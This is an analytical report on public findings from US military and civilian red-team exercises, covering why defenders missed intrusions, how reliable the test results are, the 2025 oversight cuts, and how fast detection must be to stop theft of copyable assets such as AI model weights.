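When commands called in Cyber Protection Teams during early assessments, the teams were often slow to deploy and could do little once they arrived. DOT&E reported in fiscal 2016 that this was still true of many teams. Many of the 68 teams had not received adequate training or equipment, some of the first members lacked the necessary skills, and many current members were due to leave within a year.

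DOT&E did not publish how many days the teams took to deploy. Most exercises lasted one or two weeks, so a delay of even a few days would have used up much of the exercise. A real intruder would presumably use such a delay to spread.

DOT&E tested training as one remedy in 2015. From 13 April to 19 May, three 15-person teams from the Army and Navy took a pilot course at Camp Dawson in West Virginia. The trainees first learned four separate jobs: hardening a network, monitoring it, coordinating the defence and pursuing intruders. They then formed teams that combined all four, and DOT&E evaluated them in mock engagements against live opponents. In July and August it compared teams that had trained together with teams that had not. DOT&E reported that the trained teams did significantly better in early results, but that some members lacked the training, background or motivation to become effective.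 It published no scores and did not say how it had chosen the teams, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

Even well-trained defenders need to know the network they are defending. In fiscal 2017, DOT&E found that some teams did not know the network well enough to start helping quickly. Some were understaffed and had little experience with their tools, and some spent much of their visit on local administrative requirements.

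US Africa Command avoided several of these problems by setting up a separate connection between its headquarters network and its assigned teams at Fort Gordon, Georgia, so that they could work on the network continuously. The teams no longer had to travel before they could help, and they got to know the network. The Navy planned to put defenders aboard its major warships with a standard set of tools for spotting and recording abnormal activity. The Air Force planned to train defenders for particular kinds of mission.

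In fiscal 2016, DOT&E found that Cyber Protection Teams responded well when they worked with hunt teams, which search a network for intruders without waiting for an alert, to detect red teams. A year later, it found the Cyber Protection Teams effective where they were well trained or had been able to learn and work on the networks they defended. They helped local staff review alerts and logs faster, and could investigate suspicious activity that might otherwise have waited.

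### What helped defenders respond faster

DOT&E found in fiscal 2017 that local defenders tended to do better when they could see the data from their network's sensors, which in some places went only to the regional defenders or the tier above them. Local defenders could also respond faster when they had authority to take certain actions with little outside coordination. Organisations that defended themselves successfully often departed from the formal division of labour.

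Suppose an intruder moves to a new machine every three hours. If local defenders need an hour to confirm an alert and can then disconnect the machine themselves, they may catch the intruder there. If they need another four hours to get approval from a regional centre, the intruder will have moved at least once. Better analysts would not solve this, because the approval alone takes longer than the intruder needs to move.

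A local team with authority to act may disconnect something another unit depends on, or alert an intruder whom the regional centre is tracking across several networks. It also can't close footholds on networks it does not control. In a fiscal 2018 assessment, a red team's break-in at one command allowed a second red team to attack another command, because the two commands' networks had a mutual trust relationship. Cleaning up the second command's network would not have closed the way in, and DOT&E recommended that commands account for this risk when designing and monitoring such connections.

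Playbooks, which are written plans for responding to particular kinds of attack, can save time because staff have already decided who does what. Several commands began writing them in fiscal 2014, and DOT&E paid for practice drills. In fiscal 2017 DOT&E counted up-to-date playbooks among the practices of successful defenders. But a playbook may not work if nobody has tried it under realistic conditions, and in fiscal 2021 DOT&E warned that a lack of realistic training was leaving both skills and playbooks immature. Staff with immature skills and playbooks would be unable to detect attacks quickly or respond effectively.

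Experienced defenders hindered red teams more consistently. They knew what normal activity on their network looked like, and some wrote their own detection tools (DOT&E called them "skilled hobbyists"). Civilian employees and contractors often stayed long enough to learn this. Military staff on fixed tours often lacked the time to gain enough experience, or left the department once they had it. In fiscal 2019, DOT&E named a shortage of cyber expertise as the root cause of several failings, including slow detection and poor reactions to attacks.

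Defenders can also gain time by making it harder for an intruder to spread. In fiscal 2015, some prevented the red team from expanding its foothold by allowing only approved programs to run on their network, a practice called application whitelisting. Layered defences also slowed the red team and forced it to use more advanced tools. DOT&E suggested that such delays might give a command enough time to keep its critical missions going.

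### Did containment improve?

The analysis of fiscal 2014 to 2017 that showed detection improving also found that defenders needed to process reported incidents faster and more accurately. This suggests that defenders did not always respond quickly, even as they detected more intrusions. DOT&E did not publish how long defenders typically took to act on a report or how often they drew the wrong conclusion from one.

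In fiscal 2018, red teams increasingly had trouble keeping access they had gained. Defenders may have been finding them and cutting off their access, but red teams could also have lost access without anyone noticing them, for example if a routine update fixed the flaw they were using or an employee changed a stolen password.

In fiscal 2019, defenders rarely responded quickly and effectively, and recoveries were also rare. DOT&E said defenders' timelines for detection and recovery were either nonexistent or too long to be useful in wartime. But few exercises allowed red teams to cause major damage, so defenders often had nothing to recover from. The rarity of recoveries is therefore weaker evidence of poor performance than the rarity of quick, effective responses.

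By fiscal 2023, defenders were stopping more red teams before they reached their objectives. DOT&E credited both better outer defences and faster detection and response, but did not say how much each contributed. Red teams that got inside still generally succeeded, so the better outer defences may explain more of the improvement.

DOT&E's published findings on the exercises of fiscal 2014 to 2023 don't give containment times in hours or days. The office described responses as "rapid", "timely" or "not quick enough", without giving a threshold. The only figure that could be mistaken for a response time, 60 days from fiscal 2018, is how long a major command took to fix all the vulnerabilities an assessment had found, after its leaders made this a top priority.

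Without these times, nobody outside the government can compare the defenders' speed with an intruder's. A six-hour response would be fast enough against an intruder who needs a week to reach the goal, but too slow against one who needs an hour.

### Fighting through

In fiscal 2014, the networks DOT&E assessed met more than 85% of the relevant security standards overall, but red teams still got in because one weak point was enough. DOT&E concluded that a determined attacker could probably gain a foothold in most of the department's networks. It wanted defenders and ordinary users to learn to "fight through" cyber attacks and complete their mission anyway, as troops learn to do under physical attack.

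A year later it recommended that the department follow Microsoft in assuming that attackers have already compromised every system. In fiscal 2016, DOT&E called for systems that could support essential missions even when compromised, and for defenders who could quickly restore them after an attack. By this standard, a command can succeed by fighting through the attack, moving its aircraft or delivering its supplies on time even if the red team is still inside the network when the exercise ends.

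The approach also makes the defenders' task smaller by letting them concentrate on the information, networks and devices that critical missions depend on, which the military calls "key cyber terrain". By fiscal 2017, DOT&E had seen some defenders choose and monitor this terrain well enough to stop red teams from degrading critical missions. But it had seen few commands show they could fight through a major attack, although the chairman of the Joint Chiefs had ordered such training in 2011.

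Regular practice seems to help commands keep operating under cyber attack. In fiscal 2020, DOT&E reported that commands that trained this way sustained their critical missions better and with fewer losses. It gave no figures, and commands that volunteer for such training may have had better defences to begin with. Exercise planners still seldom allowed serious disruption. In fiscal 2022, DOT&E asked for a "fight-through objective" in every major exercise and said it had limited data on whether commands could sustain their missions against an advanced attacker. The following year, it warned that such an attacker would probably degrade critical missions until the department had developed and routinely practised ways to fight through.

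The goal of completing the mission does not cover the theft of information. Systems keep working while an intruder copies files, so a command could complete its mission even though its plans had been stolen. Restoring deleted files from a backup would not make stolen information secret again.

DOT&E did take theft into account when the theft threatened the mission being tested. In fiscal 2019, red teams helped the opposing force in exercises use stolen information and showed that this could severely degrade US missions. Other thefts cause harm much later, and a command does not limit that harm by keeping its mission going during an exercise. When DOT&E studied past break-ins at defence contractors, it found that the stolen information could help adversaries attack major US weapon systems and the missions that rely on them.

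DOT&E also supports an approach called Zero Trust, which deals with theft more directly. It too assumes that intruders are already inside, but it uses encryption and strict controls on who can open each piece of data, so an intruder who gets into the network can't open everything on it. DOT&E saw benefits where commands had adopted parts of Zero Trust, but by fiscal 2023 it had not seen a complete version in use and expected full adoption to take several more years.

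## Why did defenders miss intrusions?

Defenders missed red teams because of failures at every stage from detecting an intrusion to responding to it. Some networks lacked working sensors, and many sensors could not detect the red teams' methods. Staff left logs unread, mistook attacks for ordinary faults or passed on reports too slowly. DOT&E found examples of all these failures but rarely published how many missed intrusions each one caused, so outsiders cannot rank them by importance.

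### Missing and badly configured sensors

The Host-Based Security System, the military's monitoring software for individual computers, had wrong or ineffective settings in most of the installations DOT&E examined in fiscal 2012, as it had the year before.

According to DOT&E, in-depth reviews in fiscal 2012 and 2013 found that the system's inventories of computers contained errors an attacker could exploit to get around its protection. The reviews also found that staff had misunderstood the set-up rules, and that the rules for blocking intrusions were hard to find or understand. Staff investigating a failure had to use awkward query tools that gave them incomplete or inconsistent information. In fiscal 2015 DOT&E was still finding new shortcomings, which the Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA) then addressed.

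Inventory errors are serious because defenders may rely on the inventory to check which computers are protected. If a base has 1,000 computers but its inventory lists only 900, all of them protected, defenders would see 100% coverage, and an intruder on one of the other 100 might not set off an alarm.

The testers examined the installations directly, so the faults are well established, but their effect on detection is less certain. DOT&E credited the system with many local improvements in detection despite its faults, and did not publish whether red teams went unnoticed more often where the settings were wrong.

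Some networks had hardly any sensors. In fiscal 2019, DOT&E observed that most networks the US military shares with its allies had no service provider assigned to defend them. Most also lacked the sensors a provider would need. Probably only local staff or users could have noticed an intruder on such a network.

Buying more equipment did not always help. In 2016 the Army and Air Force began to install Joint Regional Security Stacks, room-sized sets of equipment meant to centralise network security by region. According to DOT&E, they did so without operational testing, although earlier tests had shown that defenders could not use the stacks effectively. DISA assessed the stacks in September 2017 and found serious deficiencies in the technology, procedures and training. DISA later shut down the stacks on the military's secret network, partly because of poor results there, DOT&E reported in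 fiscal 2020.

### Logs that nobody kept or read

Logs can help defenders find an intruder who sets off no alarm, but only if they keep and review them. In fiscal 2011 DOT&E found that the commands and services it assessed had become worse at both. A year later most of the audit logs DOT&E checked did not meet the minimum requirements. Defenders also missed attacks on weapon systems because nobody read the logs. The civilian agency that CISA tested in 2023 deleted its logs after two or three months.

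Defenders caught red teams by reading logs in both fiscal 2014 and fiscal 2015, which is good evidence that reading logs helps. But DOT&E did not publish how many log reviews missed a red team that was on the network, so these successes don't show how often a review finds an intruder.

Logs are also more useful when defenders compare them across machines, because one machine's log may show an unfamiliar login and another's an unusual file transfer, and neither may look alarming alone. In fiscal 2016 DOT&E recommended collecting logs centrally and comparing them, so that defenders could quickly detect and track an intruder. By fiscal 2019 Cyber Command and the armed services had pooled large numbers of logs and made them searchable. This let defenders look for the same intruder across separate networks and over much longer periods, but DOT&E had not yet assessed how well it worked.

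A central copy of the logs also makes it harder for an intruder to hide by altering the log on a machine he controls. DOT&E cited the SolarWinds attackers, who erased signs of their presence in commercial networks and kept their access for months.

### Known signatures and unusual behaviour

Security software can recognise an attack in two main ways. One is signature detection, which compares files and network traffic with a list of patterns from known attacks, such as a piece of code that appears in one malicious program. It causes few false alarms if the patterns are specific enough, because harmless files rarely contain them. But it misses any attack whose pattern is not on the list, so staff have to keep the list up to date. In fiscal 2011, DOT&E found cases where staff had not routinely updated it.

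Behaviour detection compares activity with what is normal for a user, machine or network. If an employee's account usually opens 40 files a day but opens 4,000 one night, the software can raise an alarm even though every file and program involved is legitimate. The infrastructure operator in CISA's second published test noticed a stolen digital key this way, because somebody was using it at odd times.

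Signatures, the military's main detection method in fiscal 2015, were of little use against red teams that misused software already on the networks. A year later, DOT&E reported that stolen passwords were such a problem because defenders had no sensors that could tell an intruder using an approved password or program from the employee who was supposed to be using it. Defenders could detect these intruders only by noticing unusual behaviour, and few had tools for that.

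In fiscal 2017, DOT&E found much higher detection rates for red teams that had to bring in unauthorised tools than for those that used tools already on the network. This is the best evidence that defenders missed intrusions because red teams used existing tools. Part of the difference may arise because red teams need their own tools mostly where defenders have locked down the existing ones, and defenders who do that may also be better at noticing intruders. DOT&E did not say whether it compared the two kinds of attack on the same networks. Still, the size of the difference and the technical explanation for it make the use of existing tools one of the better-supported causes.

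### Why behaviour detection raises so many false alarms

In fiscal 2015 DOT&E recommended that the department add behaviour-based sensors, but it did not publish how many false alarms they would cause. Employees work late, change jobs and install new software, so unusual behaviour is common and nearly all of it is harmless. Most alarms from even an accurate detector will therefore be false.

Suppose a network produces 1,000,000 events a day, such as logins and file transfers, and 10 of them are hostile. The detector catches 90% of the hostile events and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones. It then raises

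- 10 × 0.9 = 9 true alarms
- 999,990 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000 false alarms.

Fewer than 1% of the alarms are real. If an analyst needs ten minutes to check each one, checking a day's alarms takes about 168 hours, or 21 analysts working eight-hour shifts. With fewer analysts, most alarms will go unchecked or get only a glance. Analysts may also learn to ignore them, as the operators of one weapon did with a warning that was always red.

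Catching more of the hostile events would hardly raise the share of alarms that are real, because even catching all of them would add only one true alarm. That share depends mainly on the false alarm rate. For half of the alarms to be real, the detector could wrongly flag only about 1 harmless event in 111,000.

The same detector raises fewer false alarms on a smaller network. If the same 10 hostile events happened on a network with only 10,000 events a day, the detector would raise about 10 false alarms, and nearly half of its alarms would be real. This may be one reason defenders of small headquarters networks did better against red teams than defenders of large ones. But the small networks also had more defenders per user, and DOT&E did not separate the two effects.

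Defenders can reduce the number of harmless events that look suspicious, for example by restricting access to administrators' tools. If harmless uses of such a tool fall from 2,000 a day to 20, defenders can check every use.

They can also check alarms against a second source. If a second detector is as accurate as the first and makes its mistakes independently, both will raise about 8 true alarms and 1 false one. Real detectors seldom make independent mistakes, since an administrator who works at midnight for a good reason may set off both. A second source can still help. In fiscal 2020, DOT&E worked with DISA to compare the logs of the regional security stacks with separate records of network traffic from commercial companies. DOT&E said this helped the stacks' operators recognise possible attacks and adjust their tools, but it gave no detection or false-alarm rates from before and after.

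### Attacks mistaken for faults

People may see the effects of an attack without realising that an attacker caused them. When staff in the fiscal 2012 exercises mistook attacks for ordinary faults and did not report them, defenders and commanders did not know the true state of their network. Some of the staff's responses to the more capable attackers made the damage worse.

It is unclear how common the mistake was, because DOT&E gave no count. It wrote in its summary that staff "frequently" misread the more advanced attacks, but in the detailed findings it wrote "at times". Red teams seldom imitated high-level attackers that year, so even "frequently" may refer to only a few exercises.

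Someone who thinks a computer is just slow has little reason to call the security team. The staff were therefore probably less careless than Nextgov's *Military cyber assault testing yields real-life data leaks, report says* (2013) made them sound when it described them as not bothering to inform the defenders.

The staff were also used to real faults. In the same year, operators told the testers that reliability was a problem in almost a third of the systems reviewed, more than in earlier years. When systems failed to exchange data properly, operators often worked around the problem, sometimes by restarting a system, and many of these problems went unreported. DOT&E did not connect these findings with the misread attacks, but the frequent faults are a plausible explanation, since people who regularly restart a faulty system will probably restart it after an attack as well.

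The exercise itself may have added to the confusion, because staff could attribute anything odd to the planners. They would not have that explanation in a real attack, so confusion may be a somewhat smaller cause of missed intrusions than the exercises suggest.

Staff can help detect an attack without recognising it, as the operator who reported an odd display in fiscal 2015 did. If staff routinely report unexplained faults, people with more information can decide whether an attacker is responsible. But defenders then have more false alarms to sort through.

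### Reports that stalled

Several organisations may share the defence of one military network, and each may see only part of an intrusion. For example, a help desk may know about a locked account, the local defenders about a strange program, and the regional centre about an unusual connection. In fiscal 2016, DOT&E found that the many agencies involved often coordinated poorly, which contributed to missed opportunities to detect red teams. It did not publish how many opportunities the agencies missed or where they failed to pass information on.

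The slow and inaccurate handling of incident reports in the fiscal 2014 to 2017 exercises supports the same explanation. ExecutiveGov reported that bureaucratic processes also hindered defenders in CISA's 2023 test of a civilian agency.

DOT&E recommended adopting a central, standard way to report incidents and assigning specific duties to local defenders, help desks and system managers. It also warned that the same division of labour would not suit every command.

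### Were skills the root cause?

In fiscal 2019, DOT&E named a shortage of expertise as a root cause. Two years later, it also called the lack of trained and well-funded programme offices for security technology "a root cause" of many problems, including poor training for defenders. The two explanations are compatible, but both are the testers' judgement. DOT&E published no analysis that separates the effect of skills from those of tools, staffing or network size.

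Two observations support the judgement about skills. In fiscal 2017 DOT&E wrote that in recent years it had seen well-defended networks only where experienced, well-trained staff had mature and properly configured technology. The successful defences of fiscal 2018 also all had knowledgeable operators. But to know how much skilled staff improve detection, we would also need to know how often skilled staff failed. For example, if 90% of both successful and unsuccessful commands had skilled defenders, skill would not explain why some succeeded and others didn't.

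Greater skill alone was not enough for high detection rates in the early 2010s. Defenders' experience and formal training increased for about three years up to fiscal 2011, yet DOT&E still found low detection rates that year. Defenders may have needed better tools to benefit from their training, or their skills may have improved too little to matter. Detection rates were low again in fiscal 2012, when many new or inexperienced defenders arrived.

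DOT&E's 2015 comparison of Cyber Protection Teams with and without team training is a better test of skill, but DOT&E did not publish a separate result for detection.

### What else helped

Red teams can show defenders what they missed. In fiscal 2014 DOT&E arranged more contact between red teams and defenders after assessments, so that defenders could learn the signs of an intrusion. DOT&E reported that in fiscal 2020 the persistent red teams advised commands on how to configure their sensors, including for defenders who had to work off-site during the pandemic. Detection improved from fiscal 2014 onward, but too much else changed in those years to credit this practice alone.

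According to DOT&E, dividing a network into segments and giving users only the access they need force attackers to use tools and techniques that are easier to detect.

Testing security software before installing it widely can catch some of its problems. DOT&E helped DISA examine Tanium, a product for protecting individual computers, and found several problems. The developer delivered an improved version, and by fiscal 2020 the product was on more than two million Defense Department computers. DOT&E did not publish how many more attacks defenders noticed with it.

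Software can also search more data than people can. In fiscal 2021, a team led by DOT&E used machine learning to examine very large sets of the department's network traffic and found problems that nobody had detected. DOT&E did not say whether any of these problems were intrusions.

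## How far can these results be trusted?

A red-team test can overstate or understate how well defenders would do against a real intruder. The public results are probably too optimistic about defending against the most capable attackers, because red teams have seldom had the time, tools or skill to imitate those attackers. For weaker attackers, the errors are more evenly balanced.

### Why defenders might do worse against a real intruder

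Cyber tests of weapon systems are short. In one that GAO examined, the red team had only 41 hours with the system because of outside events. Because time is limited, red teams look for the easiest or most effective way in and may never try the others.

A deadline also makes a red team easier to notice, because the team has to hurry. Suppose, for illustration, that defenders have a 5% chance per day of noticing a hurried red team but only a 0.5% chance of noticing a patient spy. They would notice the red team about 40% of the time in a ten-day test. They would notice the spy about 5% of the time within ten days and about 39% of the time within 100 days.

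Red teams have also been weaker than the attackers the military worries about most. In fiscal 2019, DOT&E monitored cyber tests of weapons and other systems, and most of them used much more limited attacks than it expected from an advanced adversary. DOT&E called this a growing trend and warned that such tests could give commanders false confidence. Secrecy is part of the problem. In fiscal 2022, DOT&E reported that intelligence on advanced adversaries was often so highly classified that test teams could not fully imitate them.

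The results don't show how often defenders would notice attacks by routes that testers never tried, and some routes were off limits or outside the test plan. The weapon tests GAO reviewed generally did not target industrial control systems, and none covered counterfeit parts. One weapon used its contractor's corporate network, which the testers were not allowed to attack. DOT&E reported in fiscal 2022 that the department's contracts with cloud companies did not let it test the companies' infrastructure independently. DOT&E also found that year that fairly simple radio-signal attacks could seriously disrupt missions.

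Defenders may also be more alert when they know an exercise is under way, even if they don't know when or how the red team will attack. DOT&E's public chapters do not compare how alert the same defenders are during exercises and in ordinary weeks, so the size of this effect is unknown.

Finally, most of the tests are several years old, and some attackers have become much faster. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) summarises the break-ins that Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, investigated in 2025. Criminals who break into a network often hand their access to a second group, which then steals data or demands a ransom. The median time to this hand-off fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. Defenders who needed a few hours to act on an alert might often have acted before the hand-off in 2022, but would usually be too late now.

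### Why they might do better

Officials from one weapon programme told GAO that the testers had more information about the system and more access to it than an adversary would. Officials from another objected that the testers had asked for details of its design. They thought a test was unrealistic if the programme office had to point out its own weak spots.

Test organisations and the National Security Agency dismissed these objections. They answered that real adversaries do not face the testers' limits on time and money, and that the extra information and access help testers imitate moderate to advanced attackers more closely.

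The reply is convincing on whether somebody could break in, since a state with years to prepare may well get the design documents, for example by breaking into a contractor's network. The programme officials have a better case on detection. An intruder who doesn't know the design has to explore the system, and every scan or failed login gives the defenders a chance to notice him, whereas a red team with the documents can skip that stage. But if a spy stole the documents from a contractor, his scans and failed logins would have been on the contractor's network, and the weapon's crew would get no more warning than they did in the test.

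Some officials criticised the tests but had much weaker evidence for their own confidence than the tests provided. Officials at one agency told GAO that their systems were secure but could cite only a list of installed security controls. Red teams routinely defeated badly installed controls.

Tests without the upper tiers of defenders, such as most exercises in fiscal 2013, also make the military look worse. Some weapon tests had a similar gap. The testers limited or simulated the weapon's connections to other systems, so defenders elsewhere on the network would have had little or nothing to see.

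People may also dismiss an attack as part of the exercise, as some staff did in fiscal 2012. Where red teams operate all year, defenders might also dismiss a real intruder as the red team, unless they check every case through deconfliction.

### What year-round red teams found

Persistent red teams avoid several of these problems and found serious vulnerabilities that short exercises missed. At Pacific Command, according to DOT&E, they helped find and fix significant weaknesses that might otherwise have stayed hidden.

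Later results were similar. DOT&E reported that by fiscal 2019 persistent operations had found critical vulnerabilities that nobody had detected before, and that fixing them had reduced the possible harm to missions. In fiscal 2022, it wrote that long operations help find subtler and more pervasive weaknesses. That year it switched from organising them mainly by region to building them around selected missions, each of which may depend on several commands.

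DOT&E did not publish how many vulnerabilities the persistent teams found, what those vulnerabilities were, or how often defenders noticed the teams. Long operations probably involve more hours of work, so a red team might find more vulnerabilities even if it were no stealthier. The results are therefore good evidence that short exercises miss ways into a network, but only indirect evidence about detection. Defenders who do well in a two-week exercise have faced only the attacks the red team had time to find and prepare.

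### How little a few tests prove

Suppose defenders have the same probability *p* of detecting the red team in every test, and the tests are independent. The chance that they miss it in all of *n* tests is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest value of *p* that is compatible with such a run of misses, at 95% confidence, is the one at which the run would happen only 5% of the time:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

If defenders miss the red team in a single test, the one-sided 95% upper confidence limit on their detection rate is 95%, because defenders who catch 19 red teams out of 20 would still miss a given one 5% of the time. If they miss it in three tests out of three, the limit falls to 63%, because defenders with that detection rate would miss three in a row about 5% of the time (0.37 × 0.37 × 0.37 ≈ 0.05).

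| Tests, all undetected | Highest compatible detection probability |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 100 | 3% |

A few successes are equally weak evidence. One detection in one test is compatible with a true detection probability as low as 5%, so Transportation Command's success in 2014 does not prove that its defenders would usually catch a red team.

CISA's three detailed tests are also too few to give a useful estimate of the detection rate. If the infrastructure operator that hunted the red team counts as a detection and the other two organisations as misses, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1% to 91%. Outsiders can't calculate an interval for GAO's weapon tests.

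A large number of tests makes the results more reliable only if the tests are independent and the sample is representative. The more than 100 unnoticed data thefts at the Interior Department would put the upper limit on the detection rate at about 3% if they were independent, but they were not. If the successful DISA attacks in GAO's 1996 audit were independent, chance alone would make the 4% detection rate uncertain by only about a quarter of a percentage point. The bigger uncertainty is how typical the tested installations were.

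However, the formula assumes that the result of each test depends on chance, while testers sometimes find out why the defenders missed an attack. At one infrastructure operator that CISA tested, nobody reacted to a new domain administrator account because the alert for it was switched off. A second attempt would almost certainly have gone unnoticed too. When testers can trace a miss to a lasting fault like this, one test is strong evidence about that network, though it doesn't show how many other networks have the same fault.

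### Which tests the public hears about

CISA publishes its advisories to teach other organisations, and tests that defenders fail usually offer more lessons than tests they pass. If CISA had run 40 tests and defenders had caught the red team in 30 of them, it could still have published three failures. This selection probably makes civilian defenders look worse than they are on average. It can't fully explain the poor results, because CISA also published the test in which an operator cut the red team back to four machines. CISA also based its low opinion of how organisations defend their Windows domains on more than the published tests.

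DOT&E's yearly chapters have less of this problem because they summarise all of the office's assessments. But the failures an enemy could most easily exploit are presumably in its classified reports. The Defense Department also reviewed GAO's 2018 audit before its release. So if secrecy skews the results in one direction, it probably makes the military's record look better than it is.

### Comparison with real intrusions

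Statistics on real break-ins involve attackers with their own goals and defenders who don't expect a test. But they have a different bias, because they leave out intrusions that nobody notices.

| Intrusion | Time before detection |
|---|---|
| Rome Laboratory, 1994 | at least 3 days |
| Office of Personnel Management, discovered in 2015 | at least 14 months |
| Civilian agency with GeoServer software, 2024 | 20 days |
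| Mandiant's investigations in 2025 | median 14 days |
| Espionage cases among them | median 122 days |

The hackers controlled support systems at Rome Laboratory for several days. The Air Force's report, quoted by GAO, concluded that a skilled attacker could have brought down the network right after getting in and that the staff would have been powerless to stop it.

GAO reported that the intruders at the Office of Personnel Management logged in with a contractor's password and installed malicious software. Investigators later found more than 2,000 pieces of it on the agency's machines. The intruders took background-check records on 21 million people. No red-team test in the public record lasted long enough to show whether defenders would miss an intruder for 14 months. The persistent operations may be an exception, but DOT&E published no times for them.

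The break-in of 2024 is the closest match to a red-team test, because CISA investigated it and published a detailed timeline. The victim was a large civilian agency that used GeoServer, software for sharing maps and other geographic data:

- On 30 June 2024, the public learned of a critical flaw in GeoServer.
- On 11 July, intruders used the flaw to enter one of the agency's servers.
- On 15 July, security software on that server detected one of their tools, but nobody at the agency saw the alert.
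- On 24 July, they used the same flaw to enter a second GeoServer machine. At some point they also spread from the first one to a web server and then to a database server.
- On 31 July, security software flagged a suspicious file on the database server, and the agency's security staff began to respond.
- On 1 August, they contained the intrusion, and then asked CISA for help.

If somebody had read the alert of 15 July, the intruders would have been detected after 4 days instead of 20. Red teams had also found staff overlooking or dismissing alerts at the agency CISA tested in 2023 and at the Interior Department. The intruders were not especially stealthy, since they used mostly public tools, guessed passwords by brute force and scanned the network extensively. The web server they went through had no security software.

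Once the staff noticed the attack, they contained it in about a day, faster than most responses in the red-team tests. The investigation was slower. The agency had not practised its response plan for a long time, and the plan did not cover bringing in outsiders. At first CISA couldn't see all the logs, and it had to wait for a committee's approval before installing its own tools.

Industry figures cover far more cases. Mandiant's median dwell time was 14 days in 2025, up from 11 the year before. Kutscher thought this probably reflected attackers' growing skill at evading defences. But Mandiant also attributed the rise to the number of long-hidden intrusions among its cases, many of them on network-edge devices, which seldom have monitoring software. The median can therefore change with the mix of clients who call Mandiant, even if defenders in general are no faster or slower at detecting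 intrusions.

Ransomware presumably pulls the overall median down, because the attackers announce themselves. Espionage is a better comparison for a hidden red team, and its median of 122 days is close to the five months that CISA's red team spent undetected on an agency's Windows network. Some intruders using Brickstorm, a program that hides on network equipment, stayed for nearly 400 days. A victim that keeps its logs for 90 days would by then have deleted the record of how they got in.

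Even the espionage figure leaves out spies nobody has found. Suppose 100 intruders break in and defenders eventually find 60 of them, with a median of 122 days. By day 122, defenders have found only about 30 of the 100. The median for all 100 is the time it takes to find 50, which could be far longer.

Warnings from outsiders shorten dwell times in real intrusions. Victims were the first to detect the malicious activity in 52% of Mandiant's 2025 investigations, up from 43% in 2024. In the rest, the first warning came from outside. Most red-team tests don't include such warnings, so they probably understate how often victims eventually learn of a break-in, though not how often their own staff discover it.

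### The cuts of 2025

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered staff cuts at DOT&E in late May 2025. Defense One's *Hegseth halves staff of Pentagon’s testing-oversight office* (2025) reported that the office had 94 staff before the cut and would keep 30 civilians and 15 service members. GAO counted 126 civilian posts before the cut, 106 of them filled, and 30 afterwards, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). Hegseth said the office had redundant and non-essential functions and that the change would save $300 million a year.

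The order also ended contractor support from the Institute for Defense Analyses, a nonprofit research organisation that manages the office's raw test data. In a letter to Hegseth, Senator Warren's office (2026) quoted GAO's finding that the reorganisation had made oversight work harder in classified settings. Both changes could affect evidence on detection, since the details of cyber tests are mostly classified and identifying a trend requires several years of data. The number of weapon programmes that DOT&E oversees fell from 265 to 173.

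It is less clear what happened to the assessments of command exercises. Senator Warren's office (2025) asked Hegseth in June 2025 whether the cyber assessment programme would continue. In its 2026 audit, GAO examined DOT&E's staffing and its oversight of weapon programmes but did not settle the question. DOT&E did publish an annual report in March 2026, after the cuts.

CISA also lost testers. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump Administration Shakes Up CISA with Staff and Funding Cuts*, a contractor who worked on CISA's penetration tests said that Elon Musk's Department of Government Efficiency had cut his entire red team and its support staff, more than 100 people, and then a second red team. CISA denied laying off its red team. It said that it had ended contracts to remove duplication, that no CISA employee had lost a job as a result, and that its red teams were working without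 interruption. The two accounts are compatible if the people who left were contractors. Neither account includes the number of tests before and after the cuts, so the effect on the supply of evidence is unknown, but CISA probably cannot run as many tests without those contractors.

The agency shrank further during 2025. About 774 employees took buyouts and CISA cut threat-hunting contracts, according to Axios' *Another round of layoffs hits cyber defense agency* (2025), which reported more layoffs that October. Early in 2026, Security Management's *CISA’s Effectiveness Erodes* relayed a report that almost everyone in the division that handles relations with outside organisations had lost their jobs. As a result, fewer infrastructure operators might volunteer for tests. CISA was still publishing detailed cases in September 2025, when its account of the GeoServer break-in came out.

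The public has also lost easy access to the older military results. On 30 July 2026, DOT&E removed the links to 25 years of annual reports from its website, according to the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group. The Pentagon said this was to strengthen operational security. Babel's *Pentagon closes access to weapons test reports*, citing Bloomberg, gave the more specific reason that other countries could use AI to work out the US military's vulnerabilities from the unclassified reports. If that is right, the reports may reveal more together than separately, which is a reasonable concern. But POGO found that the files were still on the website on 17 August for anyone who knew their addresses, so removing the links had done little by then to keep them from a foreign intelligence service.

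POGO thinks the removal violates laws that require an unclassified annual report to be published online. At the end of August, Defense News' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026) reported that Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross had asked Hegseth to restore the reports and resume publishing new ones. POGO has put copies of the old reports online, but it cannot do the same for future editions unless the Pentagon releases them.

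## What must detection achieve when an asset can be copied?

Most of the damage red teams cause in exercises is reversible. Even if defenders notice it late, staff can reload a crashed server or change a stolen password. But a thief who copies a file keeps the copy, whatever the owner later does to the network.

Much of what spies look for can be copied, including war plans, weapon designs and background checks like those taken from the Office of Personnel Management. The weights of an AI model, the billions of numbers that training produces, can be copied too. Anyone with a copy and enough computers can run the model without the developer's permission. Weights are unusually large, so it is possible to calculate how long a thief needs to copy them and how quickly defenders would have to act.

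### The time a thief still needs

Detection prevents a theft only if

time to detect + time to respond < time the thief still needs.

Time is measured from the start of the activity that the defenders might notice. Suppose an intruder starts sending out a file that takes ten hours to transfer. If the defenders notice after six hours and need three more to cut the connection, they stop the transfer an hour before it finishes. If they need five more, the intruder has already had the whole file for an hour when they cut the connection.

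Winn Schwartau, who writes on computer security, expresses the same condition as P > D + R, where P is how long a protective device holds, D is the time to detect and R is the time to react. His example is a robbery at a jewellery shop where the alarm takes a second to detect the break-in and the robbers expect the police in two minutes. If the window breaks at once, they have 121 seconds before the police arrive. The police would arrive in time only if the glass held for longer than that.

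In a 2000 article, Schwartau proposed measuring the risk to a network as "exposure time", the time an intruder has to do damage unhindered. For a copyable asset, exposure time multiplied by connection speed gives the most data a thief can take. At one gigabit per second, a thief could take up to about 15 gigabytes in 121 seconds.

### How nuclear guards handle the same problem

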